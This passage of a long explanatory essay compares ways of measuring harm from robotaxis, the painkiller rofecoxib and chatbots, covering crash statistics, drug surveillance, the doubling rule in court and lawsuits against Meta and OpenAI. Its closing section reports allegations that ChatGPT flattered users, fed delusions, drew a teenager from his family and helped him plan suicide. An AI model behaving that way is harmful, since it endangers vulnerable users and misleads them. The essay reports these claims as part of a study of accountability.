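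The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the study also left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars didn't drive at the time and where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes. Another limitation is that robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure, but this can't explain most of Waymo's advantage. Even if putting people in every car had doubled its injury crashes, the rate would still have been 64% below the human benchmark.

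Critics also say that the average human driver is too low a bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. There is better evidence on whether older cars worsen human drivers' claims record. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

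Waymo has strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on city streets. IIHS's president described the cars as safer "on a limited scale" in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The finding can't be extended to other companies because Teoh and colleagues had usable mileage only for Waymo. They want a national system for reporting both crashes and miles, and warn that reading every crash description by hand won't be sustainable as fleets grow.

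### How many miles are enough?

Suppose a harm occurs at a constant rate *r* per mile, and one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving *n* miles without the harm is then about e^(−*rn*). To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *r*, a company has to drive far enough that a clean record would have a probability of only 1 − *C* if the rate were actually *r*. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 1 − *C* gives the distance:

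*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) ÷ *r*

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the company needs about three times the distance in which it would expect one event. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and got about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo, which was driving more than 4 million miles a week in early 2026, could cover it at that rate in about 16 months.

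Waymo's total is now close to the 275 million miles the formula requires, but that figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. If that death counts, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Excluding it because the Waymo wasn't at fault would mean also excluding deaths from the human benchmark when the human driver wasn't at fault. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below some level, requires data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

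Measuring the rate of a more common harm takes much less driving. Driving 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash would be enough to show a rate below the human benchmark. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explained that Waymo tracked minor collisions because they happen often enough to compare over 6.1 million miles. However, software can become better at avoiding minor collisions without becoming better at avoiding deadly ones.

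For a harm that occurs once in a million conversations, the formula requires 3 million conversations without harm, as in the earlier example of a tester reading chats. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day has that many every 43 minutes, but it is hard to know that none of them did harm. A detector as accurate as the one imagined for ChatGPT's logs would produce about 3,000 false alarms that someone would have to read, and because it would miss some cases, the test would need 3.3 million conversations. Some harm won't appear in the text. A successful test would also show only that the rate was below one in a million, which at this volume still allows up to 100 cases a day.

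The formula also holds only if the product stays the same. A new version of the driving software or the chatbot may have a different rate, so a strict tester would restart the count after each major update. The new count would take less than an hour of traffic for a chatbot, but it may take more than a year for a robotaxi.

### Injuries prevented and injuries caused

Waymo estimates that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days in early 2026. The chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, says in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the many deaths that human drivers cause.

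This argument matters most when a regulator decides whether to take a fleet off the road. If Waymo stopped for four weeks and average human drivers covered the same 16 million miles, the benchmark implies about three additional serious-injury crashes. The people hurt in them would not know that the suspension had played a part, so none of them would complain to the regulator. Someone who considers only identifiable victims will therefore tend to be too strict with a product that is safer than what it replaces.

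A company that pays for every injury its cars cause but earns nothing for the injuries they prevent may put fewer safe cars on the road than would be best for everyone.

However, none of this explains why an injured pedestrian should pay her own medical bills. The robotaxis saved other people, and she never agreed to be hurt for their benefit. A surgeon who has saved a hundred patients still owes damages to one she injures through carelessness. If liability is a debt to the person wronged, as in Cardozo's view, helping other people doesn't reduce it.

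A low rate also doesn't prove that a particular crash was unavoidable. A fleet can have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still have a fault that its engineers could fix in a week. The right way to judge the failure to fix it is to compare the fleet with the same fleet after the repair. Waymo says its crash statistics don't establish that its cars are "safe enough", and it decides whether they are through a separate review before releasing new software.

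I would use total harm to decide whether the cars stay on the road, and the facts of the crash to decide what the injured person gets. The company would still benefit financially from being safer, because a fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes has far fewer people who might sue it. It would lose that advantage only if its average payment per crash were more than five times what human drivers and their insurers pay. The Cruise settlement suggests that a payment could be that large in a notorious case.

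A lower total can also hide a shift of injuries from one group to another. Waymo's figures are reassuring here, with injury crashes down 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists, but they don't cover patients waiting for a delayed ambulance.

### Why chatbots have no mile and no crash

Once we adjust for the city and type of road, a mile is a roughly comparable measure of exposure for a robotaxi and a human driver. A chatbot's exposure could be measured in users, conversations, messages or hours of use, and the choice affects the result. Suppose two chatbots each cause one injury per million conversations, but conversations average 5 messages on the first and 50 on the second. Per message, the first is ten times as dangerous, so each company could truthfully publish whichever rate made it look better.

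A chatbot that attracts more programmers will look safer because coding chats are rarely risky, just as a carmaker's record improves when its customers drive more on highways. Researchers could adjust for topic as Waymo adjusts for location, but they would need the same breakdown for whatever they compared the chatbot with.

It isn't clear what a chatbot's rate of harm should be compared with. A robotaxi ride usually replaces a trip with a human driver, but someone who talks to a chatbot at two in the morning might otherwise have called a friend, searched the web or gone to sleep. Nobody records how often those choices end badly, and yearly surveys of mental illness can't provide that rate.

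A crash also has a time and place, and police officers, insurers and hospitals record it independently of the company. Even so, Teoh and colleagues had to settle some cases by discussion, and the 2025 amendment changed which crashes companies report. When a user becomes dependent on a chatbot over months, there is no single moment to record, and so far chatbot companies have written their own definitions of distress.

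Narrower products come closer to having a usable rate. A hospital could compare medication errors per thousand notes written by an AI note-taker with errors per thousand notes written by doctors. For a general chatbot, a regulator could take one severe outcome that outsiders already record, such as suicide attempts that lead to hospital treatment, and compare its rate per 100,000 users with the rate among similar people who don't use the product. This would leave out most of the harm, but counting airbag deployments also leaves out most crashes, and researchers use them because they are easy to identify in both sets of records.

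## Rofecoxib: a drug harm hidden among common heart attacks

The drug company Merck sold the arthritis painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx from May 1999 to September 2004, when it withdrew the drug because a trial had linked it to heart attacks and strokes. More than 80 million people took it (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*). Heart attacks are easy to identify, and hospitals record the ones they treat. But they are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to blame a painkiller.

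In the trial that led to rofecoxib's withdrawal, patients on the drug had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes or similar clotting events per 100 patients per year, compared with 0.78 for patients on a placebo. At those rates, a doctor with 50 patients on rofecoxib would have a 53% chance of seeing at least one such event in a year. If none of the 50 took it, the chance would still be 32%, so a doctor could not detect the difference from their own practice.

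### VIGOR and the missing placebo group

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two forms of the same enzyme. One form contributes to inflammation, and scientists think the other protects the stomach lining. Rofecoxib blocks only the first, so it was expected to relieve pain while causing fewer ulcers.

In Merck's VIGOR trial, patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either naproxen or 50 mg of rofecoxib a day for a median of nine months. That rofecoxib dose was twice the recommended maximum for long-term use. Rofecoxib was easier on the stomach, but 20 patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen.

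The New England Journal of Medicine published the results in November 2000 with only 17 of the 20 heart attacks. In *Expression of Concern*, the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), wrote that at least two of the article's authors had known about the other three heart attacks four and a half months before publication. The editors had assumed that the authors heard about them too late, until they saw a memo subpoenaed in the lawsuits against Merck. McGregor thinks fear of such disclosures keeps AI companies from cataloging incidents, but this one corrected the medical record.

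Including the three heart attacks raises the relative risk only from 4.25 to 5.00. It mattered more that the article presented the difference between the drugs as a lower risk on naproxen, because VIGOR had no placebo group to show which drug was responsible. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart and that chance accounted for the rest, as Justice Hecht (2011) recounts in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Felicia Garza, et al*, a Texas Supreme Court decision. To explain a fivefold difference by itself, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. Even at the bottom of the 95% confidence interval, a relative risk of 1.68, it would have had to prevent 40%.

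In April 2002, after negotiating with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Merck added the heart data to the drug's label, but not to the warnings section, and kept selling the drug.

### APPROVe and the withdrawal

Better evidence came from APPROVe, Merck's trial of whether three years of rofecoxib would prevent colon polyps. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that the trial randomly assigned 1,287 people to 25 mg of rofecoxib a day and 1,299 to a placebo. Outside experts reviewed each suspected heart attack, stroke or other clot without knowing which pills the patient had taken. They confirmed events in 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. Allowing for the time each group spent on treatment, the relative risk was 1.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11.

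The trial's safety board and steering committee recommended stopping about two months early. Merck announced the withdrawal on September 30, 2004.

At first, the extra risk seemed to begin only after 18 months of use. Bresalier and colleagues found this pattern in an analysis they hadn't planned, so it was weaker evidence than the main result. The trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), put the ratio at 1.79 for a slightly different set of events and found that it didn't change much over time. A pooled analysis of Merck's trials, summarized in AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, also found extra heart attacks in both short and long trials. The timing later mattered in court because many people had taken the drug for only a few weeks.

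### Estimating the total

In 2005, the FDA researcher David Graham and his colleagues estimated that rofecoxib had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The calculation has three inputs:

extra cases = years of use × background rate × (relative risk − 1)

American pharmacies had dispensed about 106.7 million rofecoxib prescriptions, 17.6% of them for the high dose. Graham and his colleagues used a relative risk of 5 for the high dose, from VIGOR, and 2 for the standard dose, from APPROVe. For the background rate, they used 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 people per year, the range in studies of people who took similar painkillers. These inputs reproduce the published range if the average prescription lasted about 25 days, or 7.3 million years of use in total. The published range works out to one extra case for every 760 to 1,200 prescriptions.

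The result depends heavily on the relative risks. Graham's team had also studied 1.4 million painkiller users in California and found lower ratios: 1.23 for the standard dose and 3.00 for the high dose, compared with people who had stopped taking such drugs. With those ratios, the same calculation gives about 31,000 to 49,000 extra cases. Neither set of ratios is clearly right. The California ratio for the standard dose could be due to chance, and the high-dose ratio is based on only 10 heart attacks among users. The trial ratios are less prone to bias, but VIGOR's compares rofecoxib with naproxen instead of with no drug. The total was probably in the tens of thousands either way.

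Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a potential worldwide total of 1.3 million extra events, calculated by applying APPROVe's 16 per 1,000 patients to all 80 million users. That is probably much too high, because APPROVe's patients took rofecoxib for 2.4 years on average, and the American figures, at 25 days per prescription, imply that most people took it for far less time.

### Why doctors' reports came too late

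Drug regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports from doctors, patients and companies. These don't give a rate of harm, so regulators often use the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the mix of complaints about one drug with the mix for all other drugs:

proportional reporting ratio = event's share of the drug's reports ÷ event's share of all other drugs' reports

A common rule is to investigate when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test suggests that the difference isn't due to chance.

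Suppose a million people take a new drug for a year. It gives 200 of them a skin disease that hardly anyone gets otherwise, and it raises the number of heart attacks among them from 8,000 to 16,000. Doctors recognize the skin disease as a typical drug reaction and report one case in ten. They report only one heart attack in a thousand, because they have no reason to suspect the drug. The regulator receives 4,000 reports about the drug in all, mostly about minor complaints.

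| Event | Reports about the new drug | Reports about all other drugs | Reporting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin disease | 20 of 4,000 (0.5%) | 200 of 1,000,000 (0.02%) | 25 |
| Heart attack | 16 of 4,000 (0.4%) | 4,000 of 1,000,000 (0.4%) | 1 |

The drug causes 40 times as many heart attacks as skin reactions, but only the skin reactions stand out. Heart attacks go unnoticed partly because doctors seldom report them and partly because they already make up a noticeable share of the reports about other drugs. If the new drug also caused a wave of reports about an unrelated complaint, such as nausea, the share for heart attacks would fall even though the number of heart attacks hadn't changed.

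*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) examined reports on rofecoxib in the World Health Organization's database, which collects reports from more than 100 countries. It used a statistic similar to the reporting ratio but more cautious, because it discounts results based on few reports, with the same threshold of 2. The first report of an acute heart attack on rofecoxib arrived in late 2003. The statistic crossed the threshold in the last quarter of 2004, when the drug was already off the market, and reached 48.5 in 2008, more than three years after the drug was withdrawn.

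About 93% of the 2,422 heart attacks in these reports had happened before the withdrawal. Patadia and colleagues conclude that publicity drove the later surge in reports, and they suspect that lawyers looking for clients contributed. Their listed search terms don't include plain "myocardial infarction", the general medical name for a heart attack, so they may have missed some earlier reports. But the number of reports peaked years after the drug's last sale, so it was clearly measuring something other than danger to patients.

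### Searching the records instead

The FDA created its Sentinel system for active surveillance in 2008. By 2016, it covered 178 million members of American health plans.

Suppose the FDA suspects that a new painkiller causes heart attacks. Its researchers write a program that finds people who just started the drug and similar people who just started an older one, then counts hospital admissions for heart attacks in each group. Each insurer or health system runs the program on its own records and returns only the totals, so it doesn't have to share patients' files.

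This method doesn't depend on any doctor suspecting the drug, and it works well for common events. At a background rate of 8 heart attacks per 1,000 people per year, 100,000 years of use should produce about 800 heart attacks if the drug has no effect. Chance would rarely change that total by more than about 60, while a drug that raised the risk by half would bring it to about 1,200. Bias is a greater danger than chance, since people who take a new painkiller may be older or sicker than those who don't.

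Patadia and colleagues tested the approach on records of about 30 million Europeans. By the third quarter of 2000, people taking rofecoxib had 4.5 times the heart attack rate of people who weren't. The researchers suggest that a working system would have found this by 2001, allowing for delays in getting the data.

They also warn that their method doesn't correct for other differences between users and non-users. This warning seems justified, because they found 49 heart attacks in about 5,560 years of use in 2000. That rate, 8.8 per 1,000 years, is within the range Graham's team used as the background rate for similar patients not taking rofecoxib. Much of the fourfold difference may therefore reflect who was taking the drug. The estimate later settled at around twofold.

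Moslemzadeh and colleagues tried to deal with this problem in British medical records. In one analysis, they matched 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 users who hadn't. Current users had an 18% higher risk than past users, and the difference became statistically significant with three years of data. In the other, they compared each patient with themselves, checking whether they were more likely to have been on rofecoxib in the three months before the event than in earlier periods. This removes the effect of anything constant about a person, such as their genes. It gave an 83% higher risk and a signal after two years. That estimate is probably too high because prescriptions were rising, which made any patient more likely to be on the drug just before the event than earlier, even if it did no harm.

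Neither study shows that earlier detection would have led to an earlier withdrawal. The FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000, so a strong warning already existed when the European signal would have appeared. But using records to compare rofecoxib with no drug could have tested Merck's claim about naproxen four years sooner.

### From relative risk to one person's heart attack

APPROVe is good evidence of general causation, meaning that rofecoxib can cause clotting events. Epidemiology is mainly used to study general causation, as Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) explain in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter of a manual for American judges. A person who sues must also prove specific causation, which in most civil cases means showing that the drug more likely than not caused their own injury.

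Courts often connect the two with a short calculation. Let *R₀* be the share of people who would have a heart attack without the drug, and *R₁* the share who have one with it. Of the heart attacks among users, *R₁* − *R₀* are extra, so the extra cases make up (*R₁* − *R₀*) ÷ *R₁* of the total. Dividing top and bottom by *R₀*, and writing *RR* for the relative risk *R₁* ÷ *R₀*, gives

probability of causation = (*RR* − 1) ÷ *RR*

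The probability that rofecoxib caused a given patient's cardiovascular event can be estimated as (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk, which is above 50% only when the relative risk is above 2. In the APPROVe trial the relative risk was 1.92, so the probability was 0.92 ÷ 1.92, or 48%. Of the 46 patients who had events on rofecoxib, about 24 would have had one anyway and about 22 would not. If all 46 sued and had to show a probability above 50% using this formula, they would all lose, and Merck would pay nothing for the roughly 22 injuries it had caused. With a relative risk of 2.1, all 46 would win, and Merck would pay for about 22 injuries it hadn't caused.

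The answer also depends on which study and which events a court chooses.

| Evidence | Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|
| VIGOR, heart attacks, high dose compared with naproxen | 5.00 | 80% |
| APPROVe, cardiac events only | 2.80 | 64% |
| APPROVe, all confirmed clotting events | 1.92 | 48% |
| APPROVe, final analysis | 1.79 | 44% |
| British records, current compared with past users | 1.18 | 15% |

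The numbers are also uncertain. The confidence interval for APPROVe's main result corresponds to a probability of causation anywhere from 16% to 68%.

### The doubling rule in Texas

The Texas Supreme Court adopted a version of this reasoning in *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals v. Havner* (1997), a suit over a child's birth defect and the morning-sickness drug Bendectin. Justice Owen, writing for the court, held that the family's evidence of causation was legally insufficient. She illustrated the reasoning with a disease that affects 6 in 1,000 people who don't take a drug. If 9 in 1,000 users get it, other causes still explain most cases, but if more than 12 do, the drug is the more likely cause of any one case. The court said that a relative risk of 2 was not a "litmus test" and that judges must also consider the quality of the studies.

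Fourteen years later, the same court applied *Havner* to a Vioxx case. Leonel Garza was 71 and had a long history of heart disease, including a heart attack and a quadruple bypass. He died of a probable heart attack in April 2001 after taking 25 mg of Vioxx a day for 25 days. A jury awarded his family $7 million in compensation and $25 million in punitive damages, and the trial judge cut the punitive damages to $750,000. An appeals court ordered a new trial because of juror misconduct. The Texas Supreme Court then ruled that the family should get nothing.

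Hecht's opinion requires at least two sound studies that each show a statistically significant doubling of the risk, in people whose use of the drug was similar to the plaintiff's. VIGOR didn't count because its patients took twice Garza's dose, and for much longer than he did. A Merck employee's combined analysis of several trials gave a relative risk of 2.02, but it fell to 1.19 without VIGOR. APPROVe gave a relative risk of 1.92, and only after 18 months. A cancer trial with a relative risk above 3 might have qualified, but it was only one study.

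The family might well have lost even without the doubling rule, since none of these trials closely matched 25 days of use. Still, the court's use of APPROVe shows how an average can obscure large differences in risk. Hecht relied on the figure of 1.92 for all clotting events, although Garza's death was cardiac and the figure for cardiac events alone was 2.80. Among APPROVe's patients who, like Garza, had a history of symptomatic artery disease, the relative risk was 9.59. That figure comes from so few patients that its confidence interval runs from 1.36 to 416, so it proves little, but it suggests that 1.92 may have been the wrong number for him.

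The court also applied the doubling rule to the wrong question. Hecht calls it a requirement for proving general causation, which means that the drug could have caused the disease. But in *Havner*'s own example, 9 cases in 1,000 instead of 6 would be evidence of that. A well-measured relative risk of 1.5 shows that a drug causes harm, though not that it caused most of the cases.

The rule has a reasonable purpose. Without some threshold, everyone who had a heart attack while taking a drug that raised the risk by 10% could collect full damages, even though the drug caused only one in eleven of those heart attacks. The rule can also help plaintiffs. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* quotes a 1982 federal decision holding that a relative risk above 2 was enough to prove that the swine flu vaccine had caused a recipient's paralysis.

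### What the formula leaves out

A more basic objection, from the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins, is that the formula counts only *extra* cases. A drug can also cause a heart attack by bringing forward one that would have happened later.

*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* illustrates this with two hypothetical pairs of twins. In each pair, one twin takes a drug and the other doesn't. In the first pair, the twin who takes the drug dies in the first year of a study and his brother dies in the third. In the second pair, both twins survive. When the study ends, users and non-users have each had one death, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a probability of causation of zero, even though the drug shortened the first man's life by two years.

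The same could be true in APPROVe. The formula counts about 24 of the 46 patients as unharmed by the drug, because they would have had an event during the trial anyway. If rofecoxib brought the event forward for just two of them, it contributed to 24 of the 46 events, or 52%, and each claimant would pass the more-likely-than-not test. Nobody can tell from the trial whether this happened, because the totals would be the same either way.

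The formula therefore gives a minimum, provided the study is sound and the plaintiff resembles its subjects. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean case about smoking and lung cancer, concludes from this that a relative risk below 2 doesn't by itself show that causation is unlikely. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, calls it a common fallacy to treat the share of extra cases as the probability of causation. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* argues that a doubling of risk is necessary only under biological assumptions that nobody has confirmed for any important disease.

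The objection is sound, but it doesn't give courts a number to use instead. It also affects damages. Someone whose heart attack came ten years early has lost much more than someone whose heart attack came a week early, and a court that can't tell the two apart can't compensate either accurately. When the relative risk is below 2, a claimant should still be free to bring other evidence, such as a lack of other risk factors. The *Havner* court left open whether such evidence could be enough.

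### The $4.85 billion settlement

Most Vioxx claims never reached a verdict. In November 2007, after test trials with mixed results, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion into a settlement fund without admitting fault. Of that, $4 billion was for heart attack claims and $850 million was for stroke claims.

A claimant had to meet three conditions:

- medical records had to confirm a heart attack, sudden cardiac death or stroke caused by a clot
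- the claimant had to have received at least 30 pills
- the pills had to be recent enough to suggest use within 14 days before the event

Administrators awarded points for the severity of the injury and the length of use, then adjusted them for age and other risks such as smoking. A healthy person who had taken Vioxx for two years therefore got more than a smoker who had taken it for two months. Claimants did not have to prove that the drug had doubled the risk or caused their heart attack. Instead, the points served as a crude estimate of how likely the drug was to be responsible, much as some courts would award damages in proportion to the probability of causation.

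The settlement paid many people whose heart attacks would have happened anyway, and it missed people who never connected theirs to the drug. Garza's family didn't qualify either, according to Hecht. But the settlement avoided the all-or-nothing result of the doubling rule. Merck paid about $35,000 to $55,000 for each extra case in Graham's estimate. That is very little for a heart attack, and the whole fund equaled about two years of Vioxx sales at their 2003 level.

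### Monitoring chatbots as medicines

Several proposals would monitor AI the way regulators monitor drugs. In 2021, the medical informatics researcher Peter Embi proposed "algorithmovigilance", the continuous monitoring of algorithms that hospitals use. In November 2025, an FDA advisory committee discussed how to monitor AI mental health devices after they go on sale. Dai and colleagues' plan to pool users' reports, which borrows from vaccine monitoring, would also cover general chatbots.

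The rofecoxib case suggests that reports alone would miss the largest harms from chatbots. Loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts are common, so a psychiatrist whose patient gets worse has no more reason to suspect a chatbot than a cardiologist had to suspect a painkiller. A reporting ratio would also miss a harm that all chatbots share equally, because it compares chatbots with each other. If every chatbot made its users equally dependent, complaints about dependence would make up the same share of each chatbot's reports, and every ratio would be 1.

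A version of Sentinel for chatbots would avoid these problems, but it would be much harder to build. Sentinel works because the same insurer often pays for both the pills and the hospital stay. No insurer has its members' chat logs, and linking those logs to hospital records would require a trusted body to do the matching and either users' consent or a law. But a chatbot company knows its users' exposure more precisely than a pharmacy does, since a pharmacist can't tell whether a customer swallowed the pills.

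A chatbot also has no fixed dose like 25 mg or 50 mg, since an hour spent fixing a spreadsheet isn't equivalent to an hour spent discussing whether life is worth living. Heavy users may have been unhappy before they started using it. Drug researchers face a similar problem when doctors give the strongest medicine to the sickest patients, but they usually have a diagnosis to go with the prescription.

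Rofecoxib also stayed the same molecule from 1999 to 2004, so researchers could combine five years of evidence. A three-year trial of one version of a chatbot would end long after the company had replaced that version.

Randomly assigning users to different versions would partly solve this. Suppose one person in 1,000 is admitted to a psychiatric hospital each year, and a new version raises that risk by 20%. A trial would need about 430,000 people in each group, followed for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would be enormous for a drug trial, but each group would be less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The company would still need the hospital records, and it should ask participants first.

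If the trial found a 20% increase, regulators would have good reason to act, but injured users would have trouble suing. Among 100 million users, the new version would raise hospital admissions from 100,000 to 120,000 a year. By the formula, there would be a 17% probability that the chatbot was responsible for any one of those patients' admissions, and under the Texas rule the trial would not help any of them recover damages.

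## From the social media trials to the suits over ChatGPT

Dozens of people have sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot injured particular users. Statistics alone may never prove such a claim, and the plaintiffs rely mainly on transcripts, medical records and relatives' testimony. Their lawyers are using an approach that others first used against Instagram, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. State governments have also sued over both chatbots and social media, and many of their claims don't require an injured person.

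### One judge for thousands of suits

American courts put similar suits before one judge so that a company's engineers don't have to explain the same design in every case and judges don't disagree about the same points of law. A panel of federal judges can send related federal cases to a single court, which is called multidistrict litigation. California's state courts have their own version, called coordination. The social media suits use both. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers handles the federal cases in Oakland, and Judge Carolyn Kuhl handles the California state cases in Los Angeles.

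The judge begins with what the suits have in common. A committee of plaintiffs' lawyers requests the company's documents and questions its executives on behalf of all the plaintiffs. The judge decides which legal theories can go forward and whether the scientific evidence of general causation is good enough for a jury. Each plaintiff also fills in a long form about their use of the product, diagnoses and family history.

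The court then holds a few bellwether trials, which are full trials of selected suits. Each verdict binds only the parties to that suit, but both sides learn how jurors react to the evidence and what a claim might be worth. They then usually negotiate a settlement for the remaining suits. In the Vioxx litigation, the bellwether trials had mixed results, and a settlement fund then paid claimants according to a points system.

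A handful of trials is a poor sample. If juries would side with the plaintiff in only a third of all suits, plaintiffs would still have a 26% chance of winning at least two of the first three. The sample usually isn't random either, since each side wants to try the cases that favor it. A federal appeals court addressed this problem in *In re Chevron* (1997), after about 3,000 people in Houston sued over pollution. The trial judge planned to try 30 claims, half of them chosen by each side, and apply part of the result to all the plaintiffs. The appeals court wouldn't allow it because nobody had shown that the 30 were representative.

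### The Los Angeles verdict

Kuhl's first bellwether trial began in January 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known in court as K.G.M., said that she had used social media nonstop for more than a decade and that it had caused her anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia. In March, the jury awarded her $6 million against Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

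Her lawyers challenged the design of the platforms instead of the posts she saw. Section 230, a federal law, largely protects websites from liability for what their users publish, so a suit over a harmful video would probably have failed. The lawyers argued that endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters encourage compulsive use whatever the videos contain.

This resembles a claim that a car has defective brakes, but Kuhl had ruled in 2023 that the platforms weren't "products" under California's strict liability rules. Strict liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defect even if it took reasonable care. K.G.M. therefore had to show negligence, meaning the companies were careless in designing their platforms or in failing to warn her about them.

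She also had to prove specific causation. Under California law, the defendant's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, which means it contributed more than trivially. It doesn't have to be the only cause. Meta argued that K.G.M.'s troubles came from a difficult home life and that none of her therapists had named social media as the cause. Her side relied on her own account, expert testimony about addiction and the companies' internal documents.

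The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million.

The internal documents are good evidence about what the companies knew, but much weaker evidence about why one woman became depressed. A company can know that its product harms some teenagers without having harmed this one. Jurors who are angry about the documents may not keep the two questions apart, and with a single plaintiff there is no control group to show whether she would have become depressed anyway.

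The verdict matters because thousands of similar suits by individuals and school districts were still going on in August, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). The money by itself hardly matters to Meta, whose share of the award equals about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue of about $201 billion.

The next trials show how much depends on each plaintiff's circumstances. In August 2026, a lawyer for the second and third bellwether plaintiffs asked the court to try their suits together, and Meta's lawyer objected that they were "fundamentally different cases" (Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*). A month later, the two sides were arguing over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes (Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of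 Trials*). Violence at home is a plausible alternative cause of depression, so the companies have a fair reason to raise it. But it could also lead jurors to think less of the family, or feel sorrier for the child, for reasons unrelated to Instagram.

### Meta's settlement with the states

While the private suits moved slowly, state attorneys general went to trial against Meta in Oakland on August 18, 2026. They alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to keep children using them compulsively, misled the public about the risks, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. In June, Gonzalez Rogers had refused to decide the case for Meta without a trial because the facts about deception and harmful design were disputed (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026).

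Eight days into the trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) gives the main terms, some of which depend on whether Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept similar ones.

| | If rivals don't agree | If rivals agree |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's payment | $12.2 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |
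| Daily limit for users under 18 | Two hours on Facebook and Instagram combined, for five years | One hour on each platform, for ten years |
| Overnight block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., for ten years |

News reports give other totals, ranging from $16.68 billion (*Meta to Make Major Changes to FB, Instagram in Nearly $17B Settlement*, 2026) to about $18 billion. According to JURIST, the highest figure includes a separate agreement with Texas for more than $1 billion. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal on the day the states announced it.

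Meta would pay more if its rivals accept limits too, which makes sense for both sides. If Meta alone restricts teenagers, some will spend the saved hours on TikTok, which costs Meta money and does the teenagers little good. As with Parfit's harmless torturers, the harm may come from several companies together, and counting hours on a single platform can miss it.

Minnesota's attorney general calls the daily limit a "hard cap", but *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes it as a default that a parent can lift. How much the limit reduces use will depend on how many parents lift it and how well Meta identifies teenagers who lie about their age.

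Other terms apply to Meta's performance across all its young users. It must respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content, so it breaches this term only if more than 10% of its responses are late. The federal crash-reporting order doesn't hold driverless-car companies to any such rate. An independent auditor with access to Meta's data and staff will assess whether Meta has introduced the features and whether they work.

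Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the agreement leaves individuals and schools free to continue their own suits. A teenager with an eating disorder, for example, gets no payment from it but keeps her claim.

### The suits against OpenAI

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Adam had started using ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it about wanting to die. The Raines allege that it drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death.

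Families and users filed seven more suits in California that November. Four concerned suicides, and the other three came from people who said ChatGPT had fed their delusions. One of the three is the Toronto recruiter who believed he had found a formula that would break the internet. Many of the complaints center on GPT-4o, including the version OpenAI restored after withdrawing the flattering update.

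In January 2026, the chatbot company Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle several families' suits, including the one over the fourteen-year-old who had talked with a Character.AI companion for months. The settlements meant that no jury would weigh the evidence, and the companies didn't disclose the terms.

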